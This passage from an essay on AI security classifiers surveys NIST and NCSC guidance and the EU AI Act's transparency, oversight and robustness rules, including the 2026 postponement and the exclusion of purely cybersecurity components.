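Defenders can use AI for parts of the diagnosis, as in the version of SHIFT where a language model replaced the human judge. An agent that changed a misclassified file in thousands of ways and summarised the results would save an engineer a lot of work. But the agent would still be testing examples, so its conclusions, like an engineer's, would need checking on new files.

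### Official guidance and law

The official guidance is mostly voluntary. Writing for NIST, Vassilev and colleagues define attacks and describe defences, but leave each organisation to decide how much risk to accept. They advise those who use models in high-stakes settings to consider measures beyond adversarial testing, because most defences come without guarantees. They also list a trade-off between explainability and robustness, so they don't assume that a more explainable model is safer.

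The NCSC comes closer to the argument that opacity is to blame. It says that developers need to understand and be able to explain a model's behaviour to validate its security. That understanding helps them notice anomalies, predict how the model will respond to unfamiliar inputs, and decide where to constrain it with rules. The NCSC advises them to start with simple, highly interpretable models where possible and to justify anything more complex. But it accepts that complex models may predict better, and it doesn't rule out neural networks.

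The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its strictest requirements apply only to "high-risk" systems. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output, and to come with instructions that state their accuracy and known limits. Article 14 requires oversight by people who can understand a system's limitations, override it and stop it. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including measures against adversarial examples and manipulated training data. None of these articles bans black boxes, but a developer who can't explain a system's outputs may find it harder to comply.

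The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which came into force on 27 July, postponed these requirements. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

Even then, many security classifiers will probably fall outside them. AI is high-risk when it serves as a safety component of critical infrastructure, such as an electricity grid, but the Act's introduction excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. Draft guidelines from the European Commission also exclude them, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*. The Commission's example of a high-risk system is AI that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre, because it directly protects people and property. A malware detector in the same building would not count if cybersecurity were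 its only purpose.

The exclusion may not cover every product. Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission* describes a Commission document that treated AI-based cybersecurity components in wireless devices as high-risk. The July 2026 amendment narrowed the definition of a safety component to systems intended to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, which may have changed whether some devices count as high-risk. The European Union's *Recital 77* explains that vendors of products that fall under the Act may be able to meet its cybersecurity requirements by complying with the EU's separate law on the security of digital products. They would still have to meet the Act's requirements for accuracy and robustness.
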